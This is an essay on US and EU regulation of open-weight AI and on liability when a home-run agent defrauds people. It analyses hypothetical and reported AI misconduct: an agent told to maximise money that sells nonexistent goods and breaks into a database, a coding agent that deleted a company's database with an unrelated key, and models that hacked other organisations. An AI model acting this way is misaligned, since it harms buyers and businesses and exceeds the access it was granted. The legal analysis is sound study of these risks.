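In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. The bill would have applied strict standards to a large model even for trivial tasks.

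These two complaints call for different laws. If small models can be dangerous, a legislature should extend safety duties to more developers, including the small open-source groups that SB 1047 did not cover. Open-source advocates would have liked that law even less than SB 1047. Only the other complaint, that the bill ignores context, belongs to the use-based argument. It calls for rules on how hospitals, banks and employers use models, with less concern for who trained them.

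A rule about high-risk settings would apply to a small model in a hospital but not to one running an agent in someone's spare bedroom, which is not a high-risk environment in Newsom's sense. A law that addressed only his complaint about context would therefore miss the agent, even though it falls under his complaint about small models.

The rest of the message gives use-based regulation mixed support. Newsom said that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks, and he wanted enforceable consequences for bad actors. But he did not think the law should leave developers alone. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he said that developers must adopt safety protocols.

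### The state laws that passed

Later laws and bills on the most powerful models mostly still focus on developers, but they differ in what they require and in how they affect open weights.

| Measure | Attaches to | Effect on published weights | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Development and release | Publication counts as deployment and triggers disclosure | In force |
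| RAISE Act (New York) | Development and release | Disclosure, no ban | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act, later the FRONTIER Act (US House) | Development and release | Risk plan due before release, no ban | Not passed |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Development and release | Government could block a release it judged unsafe | No published text |
| White House framework (August 2026) | Release, by voluntary agreement | Leaves released open models alone | Adopted, but unpublished |

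Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they assessed each new model when they deploy it. Any developer of a covered model must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown duty, compulsory audits and ban on unreasonably risky releases.

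SB 53 doesn't really address either of Newsom's complaints. It still applies only to very large models, regardless of where they operate. But it requires less of developers than the earlier bill did. It is mainly a disclosure law, so a developer can comply without changing how it trains or releases a model.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so a developer that publishes weights must first make the same disclosures as one that sells access. Once it has made them, it may publish. The law also lists theft "by false pretense", committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, among the ways a catastrophe could happen, which is close to what the home agent did. But the risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than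 $1 billion in losses.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, though it keeps a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois has since passed its own law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

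According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, the strictest state bills failed and the ones that became law match what the industry already does. This is some evidence that the campaign against SB 1047 worked, though closed-model companies also had reasons to fight strict rules. The campaign weakened the rules on development but did not lead these states to replace them with rules on use.

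### Congress and the state laws

While the states were legislating, Republicans in Washington tried to stop them. In 2025 the House voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* recounts. The ban would have blocked state rules on use as well as on development, so it did not follow the use-based argument, though some of the same people supported both. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

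A more selective proposal came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would require the largest developers to write and carry out risk plans before releasing new models and to report serious safety incidents to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which would get $100 million a year, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

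Obernolte and Trahan's draft relies on Howard and Perault's distinction between development and use, but to divide authority between Congress and the states. Congress would set the rules for developers, and states could regulate use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* confirms that the override is aimed at state laws that specifically regulate model development. A state could still require people to supervise their AI agents.

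Obernolte, Trahan and several colleagues introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the developer's size and include independent audits, which SB 53 does not require. A developer's size is a poor measure of the danger of its open weights, because a small laboratory's model can be copied as widely as a large one's. But scaling the requirements this way protects the start-ups and volunteers whom open-source advocates worried about in 2024.

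### Kimi K3 and the summer of 2026

The dispute over open weights intensified that July because of a Chinese company that neither California nor Congress could easily regulate. On July 16 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best American models on many tests at a much lower price. People could use it immediately but not yet download it. Moonshot posted the weights on July 27, according to Froman's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, so most of the argument took place in the eleven days before anyone outside the company had a copy.

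On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had led officials to revive plans they had considered and dropped the year before. One was to put Chinese AI laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist that would in effect cut off American access without a licence. Another was an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials had also discussed a security advisory and rules to protect supply chains. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

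Several of these plans would have literally regulated use, since they applied to American companies that host or run a model and could not prevent its publication in China. Open-source advocates opposed them anyway, because they restricted harmless uses along with harmful ones. "Regulate use" was always shorthand for regulating particular uses that cause harm or carry a high risk of it. The plans would also have done little about the home agent, because its operator doesn't use a hosting company that could be held liable and doesn't sell to the government.

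Within days the administration distinguished open weights from the way Moonshot had allegedly built K3. Officials accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation as part of open innovation but condemned large-scale covert copying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table". Pressure was building in Beijing too, where the government was apparently weighing export restrictions that would cover open weights, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

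On July 23, four days before Moonshot released K3's weights, the American and British testing institutes published a joint evaluation that put the model well below other leading models in cyber capability. The timing was about as good as it can be for a pre-release test, but the institutes had no power over Moonshot. If they had found K3 exceptionally dangerous, they could have asked the company not to publish the weights, and it could have refused.

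The industry's letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out the next day. More than 200 companies and organizations eventually signed it, including Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and OpenClaw. The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers already use, and that outside researchers can find faults in open models that a closed developer might miss. It asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

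That phrase is a mild form of the use-based argument, and its practical effect depends on what "demonstrated" means. If testers can demonstrate a harm by showing that a model can produce it, the signatories could accept fairly strict testing. If somebody has to suffer the harm first, they are asking for the delay that Newsom refused to accept in 2024.

Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend after first holding back, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the critics on July 27, the day Moonshot posted the K3 weights. Writing for Anthropic, he said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer,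 because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect companies like his own from competition, but said that had never been his aim.

Amodei wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He agreed with the letter about competition and access, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a defence takes years.

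Amodei did not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its test. If its developer may not publish it, compulsory testing would ban some models, though not open weights as a category. If the developer may publish it anyway, the test only produces information. The signatories oppose "premature restrictions" on open models, so they could accept the second kind of testing more easily. The two sides therefore disagreed less than the quarrel suggested about bans based on a model's origin, and more about what a government may do when a model fails.

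By August the administration had moved towards the signatories' position. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reported that officials had considered sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese makers of open models, but changed course after the outcry and focused on making American models more competitive. The voluntary White House framework that followed invites companies to submit closed models for government review before release. Axios reported that the framework must not be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. In October *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), in the newsletter China Tech Bite, reported that the government had still not put any of the Chinese open-weight laboratories on the Entity List over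 distillation, although restrictions on government purchases were part of the emerging American response.

### The Senate draft and the midterm elections

In September, John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill tougher than anything in the House. They were considering a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The draft would override state AI laws, and the senators were still arguing over how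 much power to give the government.

A power to block releases would matter more for open weights than for closed models, because the government could not undo a mistaken release by ordering the weights withdrawn. The power would work against an American company such as Meta but much less well against Moonshot, which can publish from China regardless of what a court in Washington decides.

Another bill, from Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Such a law must either exempt downloaded copies, as SB 1047 did, or stop developers from publishing the weights.

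None of these bills had enough support to pass before the elections. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies could regulate themselves, and Trump dismissed the industry's warnings as a "hoax". Both were rejecting rules on AI developers in general, including closed ones, and neither relied on the open-source argument. By the end of September, the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the committee could now take up a bill only in the session between the elections and January.

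Democrats won both chambers in November and will control them from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat and likely chair, wants independent testing and opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test their models. Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to overrule him.

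The Democrats' demands, like the stalled bills, mostly concern what developers do before release. Stricter federal laws might make the next generation of open-weight models safer or keep some of them off the internet. But none of these proposals would impose a new duty on the person who has already downloaded a small model and told it to make as much money as it can.

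## Is someone liable when their agent does harm they did not order?

Suppose an operator tells a home agent to "make as much money as you can", the agent takes payments for goods that don't exist, and investigators identify the operator. The victims could probably win a judgment for their money, because much of civil law doesn't depend on what the defendant had in mind. Criminal law mostly does, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove a crime unless the operator knew or strongly suspected what the agent was doing.

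### Fraud without a fraudster

In the United States, prosecutors usually charge an online swindle as wire fraud, which requires an intent to defraud. The operator intended to make money, not to defraud anyone. The agent wrote the lies, but nobody can prosecute a program, so it may be that no one legally committed fraud, even though the victims lost their money. England's Fraud Act 2006 is slightly broader, because it covers someone who makes a statement knowing that it might be untrue. But it still requires dishonesty, and the operator made no statements and read none of the agent's.

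Hacking offences have the same gap. Suppose the agent had also broken into a shop's customer database to find people to write to. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Its offence of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional access. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, argues that AI agents are testing the law's assumption that a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act.

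In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reported for the Associated Press that some legal experts expected any criminal investigation to face "an extremely high burden", since nothing suggested that the companies had designed the models to hack other networks. The home operator's conduct looks worse, because the companies were testing their models while the operator let an agent loose on the public. But in both cases a prosecutor would lack evidence that a person wanted the crime to happen.

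An American appeals court has begun to settle who is acting when an AI agent acts. Amazon had won an order blocking Perplexity's AI tool, which shops on Amazon for its users. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the order because Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of hacking laws, as Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reported. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses a site through the agent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Users might still break hacking laws, according to the headline on Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), "Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might." The court left the ruling in place in September.

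The ruling makes it harder for the home operator to blame the agent or the company that made it. But it doesn't establish the operator's intent. Perplexity's users had asked for something from Amazon, whereas the home operator may never have heard of the shop whose database the agent entered.

### Recklessness and wilful blindness

A prosecutor who can't prove that the operator meant to defraud anyone could try to prove recklessness. In most American criminal law, people are reckless if they know about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. The prosecutor might have some evidence of this. For example, an operator who chose OpenClaw's "accept-risk" option can hardly claim to have thought the program was harmless. But a general warning that agents can misbehave doesn't show that the operator knew this agent would probably cheat people.

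Recklessness also isn't enough for most fraud charges, though several federal appeals courts let a jury infer an intent to defraud from reckless indifference to whether a statement is true. That rule developed for people who made the statements themselves, such as a broker who praises a share without checking anything. Applying it to an operator who never saw the agent's statements would extend the law, and courts are supposed to read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly.

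Wilful blindness is a better basis for liability, because courts treat it as equivalent to knowledge. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An operator who goes on holiday and forgets about the agent meets neither requirement, but one who sees $9,000 arrive from strangers, gets a complaint from a payment company, and then sets up a filter to delete further complaints probably meets both.

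The operator has therefore probably committed no crime at the start of the few weeks that the agent runs. Once complaints arrive and the operator understands them, keeping the agent running begins to look like joining in the fraud, and moving the money could become money laundering, which also requires knowledge. This gives operators an incentive not to check what the agent is doing, because the less they know, the harder they are to prosecute. Their ignorance counts against them only if they deliberately avoided finding out, which is hard to distinguish from laziness.

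### Getting the money back

The victims' simplest claim is breach of contract, which doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. They agreed to buy something, paid for it and received nothing. Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that contract law has accepted for decades that software can make agreements. They cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it. In their view, if an AI makes a contract on someone's behalf, that person can't object that they didn't know what it was doing.

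Victims could also claim restitution, the return of money the operator has no right to keep. A buyer misled about something important can usually cancel the sale, even if the seller believed the description was true.

Courts have been fairly unsympathetic to businesses that disown what their AI systems tell the public. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and it rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that the court rejected the argument that users can check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. In 2025, however, an American court dismissed a radio host's defamation suit over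 an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented, partly because he had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.

The home agent's victims have a stronger case than the radio host did, because the agent's messages were sales offers and the operator got the money. People who never dealt with the agent, such as the shop whose database it broke into or a competitor it defamed, can't rely on contract or restitution and need the law of negligence.

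### Was the operator careless?

To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the operator owed them a duty of care, that the operator took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The test is objective, so an operator who never thought about the risks can still be liable.

American judges sometimes compare the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of harm, $P$, multiplied by its size, $L$. Skipping the precaution is careless if

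$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose the operator could have caught the fraud by spending 15 minutes a day reading some of the agent's messages. Over four weeks that is seven hours, or $210 at $30 an hour. If the potential loss is $50,000, skipping the check is careless unless the chance of fraud is below about 0.4% ($210 / $50,000). The figures are invented, and real juries don't calculate like this, but the example shows why failing to supervise the agent at all would be hard to defend. The open-ended goal also counts against the operator, because adding "then stop" takes almost no effort.

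Foreseeability is more open to dispute, but recent events have made it easier to prove. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a problem with its login credentials. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the company's main database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy), a lawyer's commentary for Law360, warned that after that summer's break-ins, jurors may see unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. Monroy was writing about companies, and a jury might expect less of a hobbyist.

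The duty of care may be a bigger obstacle than it appears, because the general American rule that Ayres and Balkin cite concerns conduct that creates a risk of physical harm. Courts are much more reluctant to impose a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, since one careless act can cost a great many people a little money each. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost trade, but suffered no property damage, after a huge gas leak. Courts make exceptions, including for careless false statements to people who rely on them. The defrauded buyers might fit an exception, but the shop with the hacked database might struggle to.

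### "The AI did it"

California bars one defense that an operator might raise, that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The rule comes from AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, and is codified at Civil Code section 1714.46. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It has no threshold for company size or computing power, so it covers a hobbyist with a gaming graphics card as well as Meta.

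AB 316 applies only to civil cases, and it removes a defence without creating a new claim, so the victim still has to prove a duty, carelessness and causation. The defendant can also still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. An operator who can't argue that the agent acted on its own can therefore argue that nobody could have expected it to invent goods and sell them. These arguments are similar, and lawyers will spend a good deal of time disputing the difference. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted", which seems right. It stops an operator from treating the agent as a separate culprit but leaves open how much care people owe when they use one.

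### Treating the agent as an employee

Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully they chose and supervised the employees. A salesman who lies to customers to meet a target will usually make his employer liable, even if the employer told him to be honest. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the home operator would have to pay even without proof that he or she had been careless. The instruction "Make as much money as you can" is so broad that the operator could hardly argue that the agent had acted outside its job.

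American law doesn't currently apply agency law to AI agents. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of the American rules on acting for others, says that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes this as the apparent consensus and uses agency law only to analyse the problems AI agents create. He suggests, however, that the case for applying it gets stronger as agents become more autonomous. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also argues against applying it directly, and treats it as a guide to the harms that designers should avoid.

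Much of Kolt's concern is about agents that let down the people they work for. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, lists his worries as agents that know things their users don't, uncertainty about how much authority a user has given, and disloyalty. The home agent instead served its operator's financial interest very well at everyone else's expense, so making it more loyal would not help the victims.

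An employer's liability also depends on the employee having done something wrong, and fraud requires an intent to deceive. Ayres and Balkin propose that the law presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They would hold the people who design and use the programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care. Their principle is that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when courts should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person.

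This is a sensible way to assign civil liability, but a much less convincing way to assign criminal liability. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's actual states of mind to protect human liberty, and that programs have no liberty to protect. But the defendant in a criminal trial would be the operator, who does have liberty to protect. They themselves discuss *Counterman v. Colorado*, in which the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats understood how others would take his messages. The two applications they work through, defamation and copyright, mostly fall under civil law.

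A few activities, such as keeping a tiger, carry strict liability, meaning the person responsible pays even if they took every reasonable precaution. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that owners of AI models might be compared to someone who failed to lock a tiger's cage. His comparison describes carelessness, but the owner of an escaped tiger is normally liable even if the lock was excellent. Running software doesn't traditionally carry strict liability. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from agents. For now, courts mostly have negligence to work with, and a switch to strict liability would be a reform.

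### Does Europe's AI Act cover a hobby agent?

The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers", the people or organizations that use an AI system under their own authority. Article 2(10) exempts individuals from these duties when they use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity". Someone running an agent at home might assume the exemption covers them.

The EU AI Act's exemption for personal, non-professional use probably doesn't apply if the agent is supposed to make money. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, class any activity that brings a person regular economic benefit as professional. They also never treat crime as purely personal, even if it earns nothing. A single sale might not count as regular, but an agent told to earn as much as possible is unlikely to make only one.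 The Act also covers an operator outside the EU if people in the EU receive the agent's output.

An agent told to collect as many social media followers as possible might stay within the Article 2(10) exemption, although it could behave just as badly. If it cheated people without the operator's knowledge, the exemption might still apply, because there might be no crime and the guidelines keep the exemption for lesser breaches, such as those of consumer law. The exemption therefore depends on the operator's purpose and has little to do with how dangerous the agent is.

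Someone covered by the Act may still have few duties under it. The Commission's overview, *Scope and objectives*, notes that most AI systems carry no additional obligations. The main duties on deployers, including human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and they aren't yet in force. Selling things online isn't on the high-risk list. The operator of a home agent that trades honestly would therefore have few duties under the Act, even if they never checked on it.

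Two other parts of the Act could matter more. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques with the aim or the effect of distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The word "effect" helps the victims, because a regulator might not have to show that the operator meant to deceive anyone. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. But regulators would have to decide whether the loss of a few hundred euros is significant harm, and the Commission wants them to read the bans narrowly.

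Article 50 requires providers to design any system that talks to people so that they know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, and someone who builds a system for their own use can be both provider and deployer. It isn't clear that connecting a downloaded model to a free agent program counts as developing a system. If it does, an operator whose agent poses as a human seller breaks the rule as soon as the agent sends its first message. The personal-use exemption doesn't protect the operator, because it covers only deployers' duties.

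The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. The exemption mainly protects people who publish software, such as the volunteers behind an agent program, and wouldn't exempt an operator whose agent deceives people.

### Product liability and free software

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even without proof of carelessness, and it counts software as a product. After a May 2026 correction to its start date, it covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive.

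The defrauded buyers would get nothing under the directive, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data but excludes purely financial loss. If the agent had wiped a family's photographs while looking for passwords, the family might have a claim. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and AI agents fit that description rather well.

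The family would still need a manufacturer to sue. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a business builds such software into its own product, the victim can sue the business but not the volunteers who wrote the software, which partly answers the fear that open-source contributors would be liable for harm other people cause. Free supply can still be commercial, though, and whether Meta's release of free weights counts is open to argument, because a popular free model can help a company's other business.

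The operator could also count as the manufacturer. The directive's definition includes someone who makes a product for their own use, and someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it into service takes on a manufacturer's liability. Putting into service means first use in the course of a commercial activity. An operator who fine-tuned a model to stop it refusing requests might qualify as a manufacturer if they then ran it as a business, but would not if they did it for fun.

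### What can a licence forbid?

Developers can attach conditions to the weights they publish. Meta's policy for Llama 3 forbade users to break the law or to intentionally deceive people, including through fraud. The word "intentionally" raises the same problem as in criminal law, since the home operator did not mean to deceive anyone. Other developers impose no limits on use. DeepSeek published its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the software.

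The developer who wrote a licence is best placed to enforce it. The defrauded buyers aren't parties to it and usually couldn't sue on it. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright, which lets the owner ask a court to stop the use. But whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, because a training program produces the numbers rather than a human. A developer also can't see what happens on a home computer, and has little reason to spend money suing a hobbyist over somebody else's losses.

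The Commission expects providers to prohibit banned practices in their terms of use, but says the bans bind deployers regardless of those terms. A licence therefore adds little for conduct that is already illegal, beyond evidence that the operator had notice of the risk. It could do more by forbidding something lawful, such as running an agent without human supervision. The operator would then be in breach before anyone got hurt, though only the developer could enforce the licence.

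A developer that adds a condition restricting harmful uses could lose its open-source status. The Product Liability Directive describes free software as software that anyone may run, copy, study and change, and the AI Act uses similar language. The developer may therefore lose exemptions that it would keep if it allowed every use.

### When does running the agent become unlawful?

There is no single moment, because each area of law becomes relevant at a different point.

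| What has happened | Crime by the operator? | Other legal breach? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator starts the agent and leaves it | No | None in most places |
| The agent poses as a human seller | Unlikely | Possibly, under the AI Act |
| The agent offers goods that don't exist | Not without knowledge or wilful blindness | Yes, under consumer-protection law |
| A buyer pays | Not without knowledge or wilful blindness | Yes, breach of contract when nothing arrives, and perhaps negligence |
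| The operator realizes what is happening and carries on | Yes, probably fraud | Yes, as above |

Companies can lawfully tell their staff to make as much money as they can, and no general rule in the United States forbids giving an AI agent the same instruction or requires anyone to monitor the agent afterwards. Nobody can claim damages for carelessness until it causes a loss. California has had a law against undisclosed bots since 2019, but for sales it applies only to people who intend to mislead buyers about the bot's identity, so it doesn't cover an operator who was merely inattentive.

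Consumer-protection law is the best tool for acting before anyone is harmed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main US ban on deceptive business practices, doesn't have to prove that a seller meant to deceive. It can ask a court to stop anyone who is breaking the ban or about to. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa. In Europe, anyone can complain to the authority that enforces the AI Act, and Article 5 of the Act covers harm that is reasonably likely as well as harm that has happened.

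Authorities can use both of these powers only when there is something visible to act on, such as a fake listing or a complaint from a suspicious buyer. AI-specific laws in America give them even less power to investigate. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an investigation by MIT Technology Review, reported that governments can't use existing AI laws to demand information about anything short of a catastrophe, and have to sue or use investigative powers from other laws. American authorities would usually have no breach to investigate before the agent makes its first false offer, even if they knew the operator's name and the exact instruction.

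## Can the person running an agent on their own computer be found?

Authorities usually start with a complaint but not the suspect's name. Attribution means identifying the person behind an act with enough evidence to bring a case. Police can often do this even when the agent runs on a home computer, because the agent has to use other companies' services to affect anyone, and its operator is likely to make a mistake. But this is much harder than tracing an AI company's customer, and a careful operator may never be identified. Police also investigate only a small fraction of online fraud.

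### What a home computer hides

Running a model locally hides the operator's instructions but not what the agent does with them. The agent's emails, listings and payments all pass through companies that keep records, as they would if the model ran in a data centre. The only difference is that no AI company is involved to keep records or stop the agent.

| What investigators want | Agent on an AI company's service | Agent on the operator's own hardware |
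|---|---|---|
| The operator's instructions | In the company's logs, for as long as it keeps them | On the operator's disk, until the operator deletes them |
| The operator's identity | Account details, payment card, network address | No AI company has them |
| The agent's email and sales accounts | Records at the firms that provide them | The same |
| The money | Records at banks, payment firms and cryptocurrency exchanges | The same |
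| A way to stop the agent | The company suspends the account | Police seize the machine, or other firms close the agent's accounts one by one |

The last row matters most while the harm continues. An AI company can cut off a customer without knowing who the customer is, but police have to find the machine running a local agent before they can switch it off. An agent that loses one email account may also be able to open another.

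An investigator would typically start with the network address used to log in to the agent's email account. The address belongs to an internet provider, whose records may show which customer was using it at that moment. With the customer's name, police can get a warrant, search the home and examine the computer.

Any of these steps can fail. A virtual private network (VPN) relays traffic through another company's machines, so the email provider sees the VPN's address instead of the operator's, and some VPN companies keep no logs. Many internet providers put a large number of customers behind one shared address, which can't identify a single customer without the exact time and connection number. If the records are abroad, a formal request for them can take months. Companies also delete old records, so an operator gains some protection if the fraud comes to light only after several weeks. American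 investigators can require a company to preserve what it has for 90 days, and then for another 90, but they can't recover what it has already deleted.

The operator's computer is the best evidence if police reach it in time. OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions and memory in ordinary text files, so a seized computer could show what the operator asked for and whether they had read the complaints. A prosecutor would need that kind of evidence to prove knowledge or wilful blindness.

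### People caught through what they shared

The clearest case of police finding someone who ran a downloaded model at home involves an image model, not an agent. In May 2024 federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight image model from Stability AI, and investigators found it installed on his personal laptop.

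The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Brief in Support of Detention* (2024) describes how the police found Anderegg. In October 2023 he allegedly sent some of the images to a 15-year-old in Instagram direct messages. Instagram detected this, and the police received two tips through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. They obtained the account's contents with a warrant, and Instagram's information linked the account to an internet connection in Anderegg's name. In February 2024 they searched his home and seized the laptop, which held more than 13,000 generated images and evidence of the prompts used to make them.

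Prosecutors wrote that the defendant was "only caught because Instagram detected and reported" messages he sent on a single day. Nothing about the model led to his detection. Prosecutors warned that if Instagram had encrypted messages by default, probably nobody except the recipient would have seen them. They also expected safety measures in newer image models to do little to stop people like him from running older versions at home undetected.

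Police had already searched the same house in 2020, after someone using its internet connection requested known abuse files on a file-sharing network. Nobody was charged, and the search did not lead anyone to the later image-making. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the charge of possessing the images, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). The lower court had dismissed the charge because it found the law unconstitutional as applied to him, not because of any doubt about whose laptop it was.

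Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated a larger case called Operation Cumberland. Its main suspect, a Danish man arrested in November 2024, allegedly made abuse images with AI and distributed them on a website he ran. Heise online's *Europol strikes major blow against creators of AI-generated child porn* reported that users made a token payment and received a password. Most of the other arrests came on February 26, 2025, when police forces in 19 countries acted together. By then investigators had identified 273 suspects, arrested 25 and searched 33 homes.

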